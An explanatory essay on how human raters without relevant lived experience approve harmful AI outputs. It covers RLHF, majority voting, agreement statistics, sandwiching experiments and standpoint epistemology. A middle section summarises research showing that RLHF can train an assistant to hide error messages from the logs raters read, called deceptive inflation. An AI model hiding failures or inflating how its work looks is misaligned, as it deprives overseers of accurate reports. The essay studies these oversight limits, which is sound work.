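# When overseers cannot recognize a failure without lived experience

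## Human judgement in AI training, and judges who lack the relevant experience

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge the systems' output. An overseer is a person or model whose judgements developers use to train, test or correct a system. Many overseers are raters, also called annotators, who label or score items one at a time, often through a crowdwork platform.

A capable, careful rater can still approve a bad answer. In an invented example, a man who has used a manual wheelchair for three weeks asks an AI assistant how to get his shopping home. The answer is friendly and well organised. It suggests a short list, a quiet hour at the shop, and a rucksack hung from the push handles, so that both hands stay free for the ramp up to his front door. The rater reads it twice, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Someone who has used such a chair for years would object to the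 rucksack, because a heavy bag behind the backrest shifts the weight towards the rear and can make the chair tip backwards on a ramp.

The rater had enough time, saw the whole answer, and wanted the wheelchair user to get home unhurt, as he did himself. But the rater lacked lived experience, which is knowledge gained by having been in a situation rather than by studying it. A standpoint gap occurs when an overseer who can do the task and sees the whole output still misses a failure because they lack the relevant lived experience. (The word "standpoint" comes from a branch of philosophy that gives it a narrower meaning.) One sentence of explanation would have corrected the rater's mistake, but nothing in the answer gave the rater a reason to ask for one.

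### How human judgements reach a model

The simplest judgement is a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". For open-ended answers, developers often ask for a pairwise preference, in which the rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several language models. Asked to name the South African president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer.

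Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, describe how such choices change a model, in a procedure with the same name as the survey, usually shortened to RLHF. Developers first collect comparisons. They then train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs raters would prefer by giving each output a number. Finally they adjust the original model so that it produces answers with high numbers. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

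$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Developers use the reward model to score answers that no person has read. If raters have preferred the rucksack answer, other answers with the same attractive features, a tidy plan and free hands, will tend to score well too. One rater's mistake would hardly matter among thousands of comparisons, but if nearly all the raters make the same mistake, the model being trained learns to produce answers like the one they wrongly preferred.

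Developers still use human raters for this work. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but the short passage on these workers gives no criterion for who should do which task. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "experienced professionals" who helped to create data on real-world knowledge work, so its criterion is a profession.

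Judgement also enters through written rules. Anthropic trains its models towards the values described in a document it calls a constitution. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), *Constitutional AI*, the 2022 work behind this approach, showed that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgement. This is possible because a model can apply the principles and generate the feedback. A principle against dangerous advice covers the rucksack, but the person or model applying it still has to notice that the rucksack is dangerous.

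A rubric is a more detailed kind of rule, a list of criteria with points attached. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise preferences by asking practising lawyers to judge model-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had varied the prompts to produce answers at three levels of quality. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, and took less than half the time. One likely reason, which the researchers take from earlier work on grading, is that experienced evaluators recognise features of good work that they find hard to list in advance. So a pairwise choice lets a rater use knowledge that nobody has written down, provided the rater has it. Because the raters were lawyers judging legal work, the result gives no reason to think that an outsider, a rater without the lived experience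 relevant to the item, would do better with two rucksack answers side by side than with one.

Models now do much of the judging too. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model instead of human annotators to make the pairwise choices, partly to save money. Such a judge still depends on people, since researchers usually check it against a sample of human labels before trusting it with the rest. Evaluating that check requires knowing how researchers pool labels and measure agreement.

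### One label from several votes

When several raters judge the same item, developers often keep only the most common answer, the majority label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists majority vote as the label source for several of the preference datasets it draws on, including HelpSteer3 and HREF. Suppose five raters judge the rucksack answer, and the only one who uses a wheelchair votes "unsafe" while the other four vote "safe". The label is then "safe", and anyone who trains on it cannot tell that one rater objected, or why.

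In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. They argue that the field treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise. Disagreement often is noise, because raters get tired and misread things. A majority vote cancels many of these errors because different people make them on different items, but it cannot cancel an error that most of the raters share.

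Agreement statistics have a similar limit. Raw agreement flatters raters, since two people who mostly answer "safe" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form given by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026),

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label.

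Suppose two raters label ten answers as safe or unsafe. The first, an outsider, calls eight safe and two unsafe. The second, an insider with the relevant experience, flags the same two and also the rucksack answer. They agree on nine of the ten, so $p_o = 0.9$. Chance agreement is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$, and kappa is $0.28 / 0.38$, or about 0.74. If a second outsider replaces the insider and also calls the rucksack answer safe, the two raters agree on everything and kappa rises to 1. By the convention in the *Guide*, values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong, so a project manager who looked only at kappa would prefer the second pair, even though their labels are worse because both miss the rucksack answer.

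Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. As *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, alpha can handle more than two raters, missing labels and different kinds of scale, which makes it practical for crowdwork, where few people label every item. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value indicates systematic disagreement. Alpha is 0.75 for the outsider and the insider above, and 1 for the two outsiders.

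Neither number measures whether the raters are right. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends treating agreement as a context-dependent sign of reliability, and Yang and colleagues warn that raters may agree because they have all settled on the same surface features. The same caution applies to AI judges. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses to check a model that then labelled the full set. On one of the main distinctions, the model agreed with the expert about as well as a second expert did (kappa of 0.52 versus 0.54). In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), one author labelled 50 items and matched the AI judge on 39, for a kappa of 0.633. These checks are ordinary and probably reasonable for the technical distinctions in those two papers. But if the person who supplies the reference labels misses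 a cue (a feature of an output, such as a gesture or phrase, whose meaning insiders know), a judge that also misses it will still pass the check.

### Weak overseers and strong models

Most research on the limits of human judgement in AI training concerns a capability gap, in which the overseer misses a failure because the task exceeds their skill or time, rather than a lack of relevant experience. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual question as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system, and methods for doing this are called scalable oversight. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the common setup as a powerful model that nobody fully trusts and a weaker judge, human or machine, whom people do trust. Researchers have proposed, among other methods, having models argue against each other or criticise each other's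 answers in front of the judge. So far this is mostly laboratory work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

To test a method of this kind, researchers need to know whether the weak overseer got the right result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adapts a design for this, called "sandwiching", from a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model sits between experts above it and non-experts below it, who understand the task and mean well but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with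 what their own supervision would have achieved. Researchers revise the method and repeat the cycle, hoping to find one that works on the first try when no expert is there to check. Cotra's example was to test whether people with no clinical training, and no access to clinicians or medical literature, could get a model to give only sound medical advice.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used an answer key in place of the experts. Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, a test that includes professional subjects. Another five answered 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. Both groups could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

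Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and reached a less encouraging conclusion. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew and otherwise deferring to the assistant. That strategy works only for people who can tell when they do not know, and the rater who approved the rucksack did not realise they lacked the relevant knowledge.

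In each group of the original experiment, one person did far better without help than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions). Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results, because the design requires participants who lack something the model can supply. They could identify these two because they had an answer key. The shopping advice has no answer key, so someone has to decide whose verdict will serve as one. The judge could be a doctor, an occupational therapist, or a person with twenty years in a powered chair, which handles quite differently from a manual one.

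Sandwiching doesn't help with that decision. Bowman and colleagues define the expert evaluators as people who "have all of the skills or knowledge they need", so the researcher must find the right checkers before the experiment begins. Suppose the researcher picks doctors who have never pushed themselves up a ramp in a wheelchair with a bag on the back. The non-experts approve the rucksack, the doctors approve it too, and the experiment counts as a success. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a more recent use of the design, measures success by how far non-expert supervision falls short of expert supervision. That shortfall is zero when both groups have the same blind spot. Assuming that the experts know enough carries little risk for exam questions or working code, because people largely agree on who is competent and can often test the answer directly. The risk is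 greater when there is no qualification for the relevant knowledge.

Work on oversight outside the laboratory has the same gap. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed, and it lists who is qualified to oversee as an open question. In its worked example, on brain scans, the overseer is a senior radiologist. That is surely right for a scan, but few situations have an equivalent expert.

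### Whose experience

The relevant experience can belong to almost anyone. Consider four more invented outputs, each of which an attentive outsider might pass:

- A symptom diary asks people with migraine to fill in a form on their phone at the height of an attack, when many of them cannot bear to look at a screen.
- A plan for a surprise homecoming dinner seats a soldier, just back from months of street patrols, in the middle of a crowded room with his back to the door.
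- A parish newsletter wishes its readers a fun-filled Good Friday, the day on which Christians mark the crucifixion.
- A call summary reports that an Irish customer who said "I'm after paying the bill" wants to pay it. She meant that she had just paid.

These people don't need to share political views, and nobody has the relevant experience for every case. The wheelchair user who spots the problem with the rucksack may see nothing wrong with the newsletter. Munir and colleagues point to published research with a similar pattern, including men's assessments of street safety that missed risks women perceive, and AI systems that failed to understand the slang of the youngest internet users. Such findings need careful interpretation, because two groups can also rate the same thing differently when neither has missed anything but they want different things.

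How to close a gap of this kind depends a good deal on how it arises. If someone can write down what the soldier knows about rooms and doors, a page of instructions for raters may be enough. If nobody can, developers will have to find soldiers and ask them, and will need a voting rule that prevents four approvals from overriding one soldier's objection.

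## How a gap in experience differs from a gap in ability, information or values

A rater may approve a bad output because it is too hard to check, because the rater can't see a relevant fact, because the rater sees all the relevant facts but doesn't recognise what they mean, or because the rater recognises what they mean but doesn't consider the output bad. The label is "safe" in all four cases, so a developer who has only the label can't tell which one occurred. The developer can find out by asking what would change the rater's verdict.

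In another invented example, the organisers of a dinner for American veterans have one guest too many and send an AI assistant a photograph of the room. A small table by the entrance is laid for one, with a white cloth, a single rose, a slice of lemon on the plate and an upside-down glass. The assistant suggests seating the extra guest there. Most raters would see a sensible use of an empty chair. People who have been to such dinners know that the table honours comrades who died or never came home, and that nobody sits at it.

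A rater who approves because the table means nothing to them has a standpoint gap. Small changes to the story produce the other three cases. If the assistant had planned seating for 300 guests under forty rules about who may sit beside whom, a rater might miss one broken rule because they ran out of time, which is a capability gap. If the photograph showed only the chair and cut off the table, the rater would have an information gap, because they couldn't see a fact about this particular case. A rater who knows exactly what the table is for, but still thinks a living guest should have somewhere to eat, differs from the veterans in values.

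| Why the rater approves | What the rater lacks | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Skill or time to check the output | More time, more skill, or help with checking |
| Information gap | A fact about this case | Disclosure of the fact |
| Standpoint gap | Recognition of what a visible cue means | Learning to read the cue |
| Difference in values | Nothing | None of these |

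Scalable oversight mostly concerns the top row. Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions of it, one about limited amounts of human oversight and the other about systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Given a whole afternoon, a rater would find the broken seating rule but would still see a free chair in the photograph.

Disclosure and learning can look alike, because both may consist of somebody telling the rater something. Testing the rater on a new item distinguishes them. A rater who has been told what the upturned glass means, and has learned the cue, will catch the mistake unaided when shown a different room with a similar table, but a rater who learns that this photograph cut off a table knows nothing new about the next photograph.

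To test for a difference in values, ask the rater to describe what the output means and whom it affects, and let an insider check the description. If the insider accepts it as accurate and the rater still approves, more explanation is unlikely to help. (This takes a conversation. Telling knowledge from taste in a file of old ratings is much harder.)

### Cases that fall between two categories

Lack of time can turn into lack of information. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from evaluators who lack both the time and the capacity to review everything an AI agent did, and so judge from a partial view. The gap is one of ability if the full record was available but the rater couldn't get through it, because more time would change the verdict. More time wouldn't help if nobody kept the record, though the two cases may feel the same to the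 rater.

Help from a critic is ambiguous in a different way. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an experiment in which evaluators found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw model-written critiques pointing out inaccuracies and important omissions than they did without help. The critiques seem to have closed a capability gap, since an evaluator can usually confirm an inaccuracy once somebody has pointed to it. But a critique could also close a standpoint gap by explaining a cue. One way to tell which gap is present is to point to the cue without explaining it. "Look at the glass on the small table" is enough for a veteran who skimmed the photograph, but an outsider who looks at the glass still won't understand why it matters.

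*RLHS* (2025) distinguishes a rater with a partial view from a rater who mispredicts what will happen after the conversation ends, when the user acts on the advice. The rucksack on the wheelchair is an example of misprediction, because the chair tips on the ramp some time after the rater has approved the answer. An experienced wheelchair user cannot see the future either, but still objects to the answer. The rater has a standpoint gap if an insider could have foreseen the harm from the output alone. If the ramp collapsed because of a hidden crack, no rater of any background could have known, and the rater has an information gap.

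Some wrong beliefs are about the system rather than its output. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), priming people to hold different beliefs about an agent's capabilities shifted their preferences about its behaviour by a statistically significant amount. It is reasonable to prefer a risky short cut if the agent never slips. A rater who wrongly believes the agent never slips needs an accurate account of how often it does, so this is mostly an information gap, even though the rater may have seen every step of the behaviour.

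The hardest cases to classify are those where the gap could be one of experience or of values. Suppose an outsider learns what the small table is for and still approves the seating suggestion. A year later, after sitting next to a widow at such a dinner, they would reject it. They may have learned how much the table matters to her, or they may have come to care more about something they already knew. They learned something if they now describe the output differently, but if they only give it different weight, their values changed. Often both probably happen in one evening, and no test will separate them neatly.

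### A model of raters who judge what they can see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows what RLHF produces when raters see only part of what happened.

Let $s$ stand for everything that happens in one episode. Its true value is the return $G(s)$, which adds up the rewards along the way. The rater sees only an observation, $o = O(s)$, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, the probability they give to each possible episode after seeing $o$. Lang and colleagues collect these probabilities in a table, the belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$, with one row for every observation. The value a rater expects is then an average over what they think may have happened:

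$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

When raters compare two observations, they choose by the same S-shaped formula that reward models use, with these expected values as the scores. Standard RLHF ignores the difference between $s$ and $o$ and treats the choices as verdicts on what really happened. So the reward model learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (\mathbf{B}G)(O(s))$$

which is how good an episode looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons and a fixed observation for each episode, RLHF counts a policy (a way of behaving) as optimal if it maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Call that average $J_{\text{obs}}$, and call the average of the true return $J$.

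In their running example, an assistant installs graphics software and can keep error messages out of the log that a rater reads. When the log has no message about an installation, the assistant may have skipped it, or tried, failed and hidden the error. A rater who gives too little probability to a hidden failure will prefer a log with no message to one with an honest error message, and training will teach the assistant to hide errors. In simulations with an artificial rater, the assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

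Too much suspicion can also be harmful. In a companion example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant asks for a long log, which the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to produce the log anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

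They define both failures in terms of two errors. The overestimation error $E^+$ is how much better an episode looks than it is, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is how much worse it looks; each is zero when the error runs the other way. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average $E^-$ and a lower $J$, which means the system gives up real value to look better. By the main theorem, a policy that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a policy that maximizes $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$.

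The reason fits in one line. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

where the bars denote averages. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the difference between the two error terms has to grow. Either overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

Designers can sometimes repair this by taking the rater's beliefs into account. If they knew $\mathbf{B}$ exactly, they could look for a return function that explains the choices given those beliefs. But the choices depend on $G$ only through $\mathbf{B}G$, so any change to $G$ that averages out to zero under every belief leaves the feedback unchanged. The *ambiguity*, as Lang and colleagues call it, is the set of such changes that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce, $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$. In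 the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. The choices reveal only the average value of the two cases, so a reward function that greatly prefers switching errors off would fit the data just as well.

In a small test of four set-ups where standard RLHF had failed, a version given the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. They also assume that raters compute expected returns and form beliefs about entire sequences of events, though they acknowledge that real people do neither. They think the first assumption makes their results optimistic, and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

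### A complete view and a wrong belief

Lang and colleagues wrote about raters whose view is incomplete, and they don't claim to have applied their model to a standpoint gap. But the model can be extended to one, because they permit $B$ to be any probability distribution and the one-line argument above doesn't assume that anything is hidden from the rater. The argument requires only a difference between how good an output looks and how good it is. So we can let $o$ be the whole output in its full context, including the photograph, and let the rater misjudge what it means.

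Some numbers for the veterans' dinner make the effect visible. If the small table is a memorial, the suggestion to seat a guest there is worth −10. If it is just a spare table, the suggestion is worth +2. A plain alternative, to squeeze an extra chair in at one of the large tables, is worth +1. An outsider, who finds the upturned glass slightly odd, gives the memorial a 5% chance. An insider gives it 90%, allowing for a careless caterer. Their expected values are

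$$\text{outsider: } 0.05 \times (-10) + 0.95 \times 2 = 1.4$$

$$\text{insider: } 0.90 \times (-10) + 0.10 \times 2 = -8.8$$

The outsider prefers the small table to the extra chair, by 1.4 to 1. Under the simplest form of the choice formula, outsiders like this one would pick the small table about 60% of the time, and insiders would pick it about once in 18,000 comparisons. If outsiders supply the comparisons, the reward model learns to score the insult above the harmless answer, and training then makes the assistant more likely to give the insult.

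The break-even point is a belief of one in twelve, or about 8%. An outsider only slightly more suspicious than this one would have chosen correctly, while still thinking it very likely that the table was spare. So the outsider doesn't need to become an insider. A vague sense that an upturned glass might mean something would be enough, provided the harm is large compared with the benefit.

Because the table is a memorial, the suggestion looks 11.4 points better than it is. This is deceptive inflation by the definition above, because the average overestimate and $J_{\text{obs}}$ both rise when the assistant switches from the extra chair to the small table. But the word "deceptive" fits less well here than in the software example, where the assistant creates the false impression by removing an error message. At the dinner, the outsider already has the false belief, and the assistant need not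 have hidden anything or know what the table is.

Outsiders also raise false alarms, and overjustification better describes these cases. Suppose a sheep farmer asks how to put down a badly injured ewe quickly. A short, direct answer is worth +2 to the farmer, but a rater who has never kept animals finds it callous and scores it −1. A version padded with warnings and appeals to reconsider is worth +1 to the farmer, and the rater also scores it +1. Training therefore favours the padded version, which removes the rater's 3-point underestimate but gives the farmer a worse answer.

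### Features that a rater never notices

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replaced beliefs about whole episodes with something closer to how people think. In their version a person judges by *features*, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security flaw. Each feature $\omega$ is present in an episode to some actual degree, $\lambda_\omega$, the rater believes it present to a degree $\epsilon_\omega$, and $R_\omega$ is how much the rater likes it. True and apparent value are then

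$$G(s) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(s)\, R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

Lang and Forré state that $\epsilon$ can differ from $\lambda$ even when the rater sees everything. In their example, a person may read an entire attempted mathematical proof without being able to tell whether it is correct. That is a gap in ability, but the equations apply equally well to a memorial table.

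They also help show where each of the four reasons enters the formula. An information gap comes from what $o$ leaves out. Capability gaps and standpoint gaps both make $\epsilon$ wrong even when $o$ is complete, and the formula doesn't show which gap is responsible. Two people with different values have different numbers in $R$. A developer who has only the ratings sees the sum of the products of $\epsilon$ and $R$, so a rater who misses an insult can look just like one who doesn't mind it.

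Suppose that a rater never notices some feature. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator looks at four blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The evaluator believes the flaw is absent from all four, so the weight the evaluator gives to security flaws is multiplied by zero every time. The feedback is then equally compatible with a reward function that penalizes security flaws and one that rewards them.

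Adding a fifth block with a flaw that the evaluator notices solves the problem. Comparing its score with that of an otherwise identical block shows how bad the evaluator thinks flaws are. Designers can then apply this weight to the flaw that the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré point out that, in general, a rater must sometimes notice each bad feature that can occur, but doesn't need to understand every item.

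The same repair works at the dinner, at least in theory. If the outsider places value $h$ on a suggestion to use a memorial table and $k$ on a suggestion to use a spare one, their score of 1.4 shows only that $0.05h + 0.95k = 1.4$. The intended values, −10 and +2, satisfy this equation, but so do +10 and about +0.95, which would describe someone who enjoys insulting the dead. Designers can then show the outsider the same room with a card on the small table that reads "Reserved for the fallen". The outsider scores the suggestion at −10, which gives $h = −10$ and therefore $k = +2$. The designers can now correct the original score to −10 without asking the outsider anything else.

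To do this, the designers need to know that the table is a memorial and that the outsider gave that possibility a 5% chance. So the method makes good use of an outsider's values, but somebody else has to supply the insider's knowledge. Lang and Forré suggest that a highly capable AI model might represent the true features, and that the same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, might represent the evaluator's beliefs. They have not yet tested this proposal, and they call imitating the evaluator's beliefs its most speculative part.

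A feature may also be missing from the rater's concepts altogether. The equations then have no entry for it in the list of features, and no weight to recover. This is worse than a feature that the rater overlooks, because $G$ stands for what this particular person cares about, so designers could infer $G$ perfectly and still miss the failure. For example, a secular rater who judges advice about a shared kitchen might weigh hygiene, cost and taste but lack the concept of ritual purity, by which a clean pan can be unfit to use.

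How often this happens depends partly on how finely one describes the features. Lang and Forré note that many different belief models can represent the same feedback, including a trivial one whose only feature is "goodness". In the case of the soldier whose family seats him with his back to the door, an outsider may have no concept of needing to watch an entrance, but has the concept of a guest in distress and would count that as bad. In these broader terms, the outsider has only misjudged how much distress the seat will cause, and the kind of correction that worked for the memorial table can be used again. Nearly everyone is concerned about injury, pain and humiliation, so most standpoint gaps are probably of this milder sort.

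### Whether a standpoint gap is only an information gap

Someone might object that a gap in experience is just a gap in information. The outsider at the dinner did not know that such tables honour the dead, and neither did the rater who approved the rucksack. If a sentence of explanation is generally enough, developers need better briefing notes, and once they have them, they have no particular reason to look for veterans or wheelchair users.

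The objection is nearly right about the memorial table. The overseer is missing a fact about a whole class of tables rather than about this one, so showing them more of the output won't help. That matters in practice, but not knowing a general fact and not knowing a specific one are both kinds of ignorance, and the overseer can learn either fact from a short note.

The better reply is that some of what experience provides is of little use when put into words. Philosophers have argued about a related point since 1982, when Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. They disagree about whether she learns a new fact when she first sees something red. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, answered that she instead gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. An essay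 in The New Atlantis recounts his comparison with a type of locomotive, the C-38. A person may recognise one on sight without being able to write down its geometry, or know the complete geometry and still fail to recognise one when it comes past.

Overseers often have the information they need to recognize a failure but don't think of it while reviewing. A rater can read that migraine makes light painful and concentration difficult, pass a quiz on it, and still approve an on-screen symptom diary for people with migraine, because nothing about the form brings those facts to mind. Someone who has had migraines for years would probably notice the problem at the first screenshot.

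*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues against Lewis that even if learning what an experience is like consists in gaining abilities, this leaves open whether the learner also picks up new facts. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, adds that Lewis used "information" in a special sense, and that most people who write about the theory take him to deny more than he did. The reply to the objection doesn't depend on who is right. An overseer has to recognise failures as they come up among hundreds of items that are fine, and a rater who can't do this will miss them whether the rater lacks an ability, lacks a fact, or has the fact in a form they can't use.

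Some philosophers would deny that briefing could ever be enough. *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression* (2019) examines the thesis that, for certain propositions, whether a person is in a position to know them depends partly on that person's social identity. The reply given here is weaker, and a test could prove it wrong. The test would brief a group of outsiders with a written account of what the insiders know, then give both groups fresh items in which bad outputs are rare and the cue is unmarked. If the outsiders catch as many bad outputs as the insiders do, without raising more false alarms, then the objection is correct for items of that kind and a written briefing is enough. It could easily be enough for upturned glasses but not for migraine.

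## What standpoint epistemology claims, and the objections

Standpoint epistemology is a theory of how people's place in society affects what they know. Its best-known claim is that people with little power sometimes understand a social arrangement better than the people who benefit from it. Its supporters disagree about whether outsiders can ever gain the same understanding, which matters to a developer choosing between briefing outsiders and recruiting insiders.

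The idea began in Marxism. In 1922 the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács argued that the owning class tends to accept capitalism as natural and just, while workers are in a position to understand how it operates, though they do not automatically do so. He used "class consciousness" to mean an awareness of their historical role that workers could come to have, not the opinions of individual workers or an average of them.

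The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock extended the idea to women in 1983. She applied Marx's analysis of workers to the division of labour between the sexes, and held that women's experience fosters more accurate beliefs (Wu, 2023, *Those Who Know Better*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists the sociologists Dorothy Smith and Patricia Hill Collins and the philosopher of science Sandra Harding among the others who reworked the proletarian standpoint this way. Smith had already used women's perspective to criticise sociology in 1974. Collins wrote about Black women who worked as domestic helpers in white households and saw the family up close without belonging to it, a position she called the "outsider within". Harding wanted research to start from questions that women's lives raise, such as whether nature or culture makes them do a second day's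 work at home.

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, separates three claims:

- Knowledge is socially situated. What people live through affects what they notice and which concepts they have. This is true of everyone: a landlord knows things about late rent that a tenant doesn't, and the tenant knows things about the boiler.
- Some disadvantaged positions bring an advantage on some questions. If a city hires an able-bodied designer to make a block accessible, a disabled resident may be better placed to say what needs changing.
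- A standpoint is an achievement. People reach it by reflecting critically on their position, usually with others, and don't inherit it by belonging to a group.

Toole uses "advantage" to mean being more likely to be right, either because one has more of the relevant evidence or because one handles it more competently. Suppose two friends add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they are usually equally accurate, neither has a reason to trust one answer over the other. But a friend who never looked at the bill would have less evidence, and one who had drunk too much wine would handle the evidence badly. An experienced wheelchair user has both kinds of advantage over the rater who approved the rucksack, because they have more evidence of how chairs tip and are in the habit of looking out for it.

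Alison Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) reports that supporters of standpoint theory agree it must not assume automatic privilege, the idea that members of a group know better simply by being members. The theory is often misread as assuming this, but it holds that a standpoint has to be achieved. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, uses "perspective" for what comes with a social position and "standpoint" for the critical understanding that takes work. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, make the same distinction in AI development between belonging to a demographic group and having a standpoint associated with it. A developer who recruits raters by the demographic box they tick on a form knows only that they belong to the group, not whether they have the standpoint.

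By Tilton's definitions, a rater with a standpoint gap usually lacks a perspective. The wheelchair user doesn't need a theory of how society treats disabled people to object to the rucksack. The philosopher Quill Kukla, however, counts this sort of knowledge as a standpoint advantage, along with city dwellers' ease in a crowd. Tilton objects that Kukla's account makes marginalised people's knowledge no more special than a mechanic's knowledge of cars. That is a fair objection if one wants a theory of oppression, but Kukla's account is useful for choosing raters, because soldiers, sheep farmers and practising Christians also know things from experience, and nobody has to settle whether they are oppressed before asking them.

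### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for an advantage runs roughly as follows:

1. People's social position affects the evidence they meet.
2. People who bear the costs of a practice meet more evidence of how it works.
3. By reflecting on that evidence together, they develop concepts for it.
4. So they are better placed than others to answer questions about that practice.

Few people dispute that social position affects the evidence a person has. Tilton suggests, for example, that a woman who works in a philosophy department will probably judge whether it is sexist more accurately than a man will. The dispute is over who shares a position. Hartsock wrote about women's experience in general, and in 1997 Susan Hekman accused her of essentialism, or treating all women as fundamentally alike. Hartsock denied it. Harding avoided the problem by arguing that women's lives supply questions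 to start from, rather than a single outlook that every woman has. For example, women with very different daily lives can all ask why the housework falls to them.

Harding's answer saves the premise but makes group membership a rougher guide to who knows what. One veteran may have patrolled streets while another kept the accounts at a depot, and perhaps only the first would notice that a guest's chair has its back to the door.

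The claim that people who bear a burden also have evidence about it needs more support, and Tilton offers three reasons for it. People whom a social role demeans are more likely to notice that others are pushing them into it. They also feel a conflict between the stereotypes about them and what they know of themselves, and they have an incentive to find out what is going on. Differences in power can also affect what people pay attention to. A servant has to learn an employer's moods, while the employer can get by without learning the servant's. Wu quotes James Baldwin, who wrote of a life spent "watching white people and outwitting them, so that I might survive".

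But hardship can mislead people or keep them from knowledge. Uma Narayan points out that oppression often consists partly in denying people an education. The philosopher Lidal Dror adds that oppressed people may suffer from false consciousness, believing the story that justifies their treatment. Walter and Mossner (2026) report in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* that Dror thinks historians and social scientists who can do systematic research are best placed to understand how marginalisation works.

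Toole grants that experience doesn't guarantee insight and claims only that it tends to help. Another reply relies on what Alison Jaggar called outlaw emotions, feelings that clash with what a person thinks they ought to feel. A woman may believe that a sexist compliment should flatter her and still feel uneasy. Her unease gives her a reason to doubt that belief, but not proof, because unease can also be mistaken.

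The premise seems most secure for questions about effects. A woman refused a loan by her bank's software knows what the refusal did to her family but may not know why it happened, while a researcher with the bank's records could know the reason and miss the effects. This matters for overseers because they often have to judge effects, such as whether a piece of advice will hurt the person who takes it.

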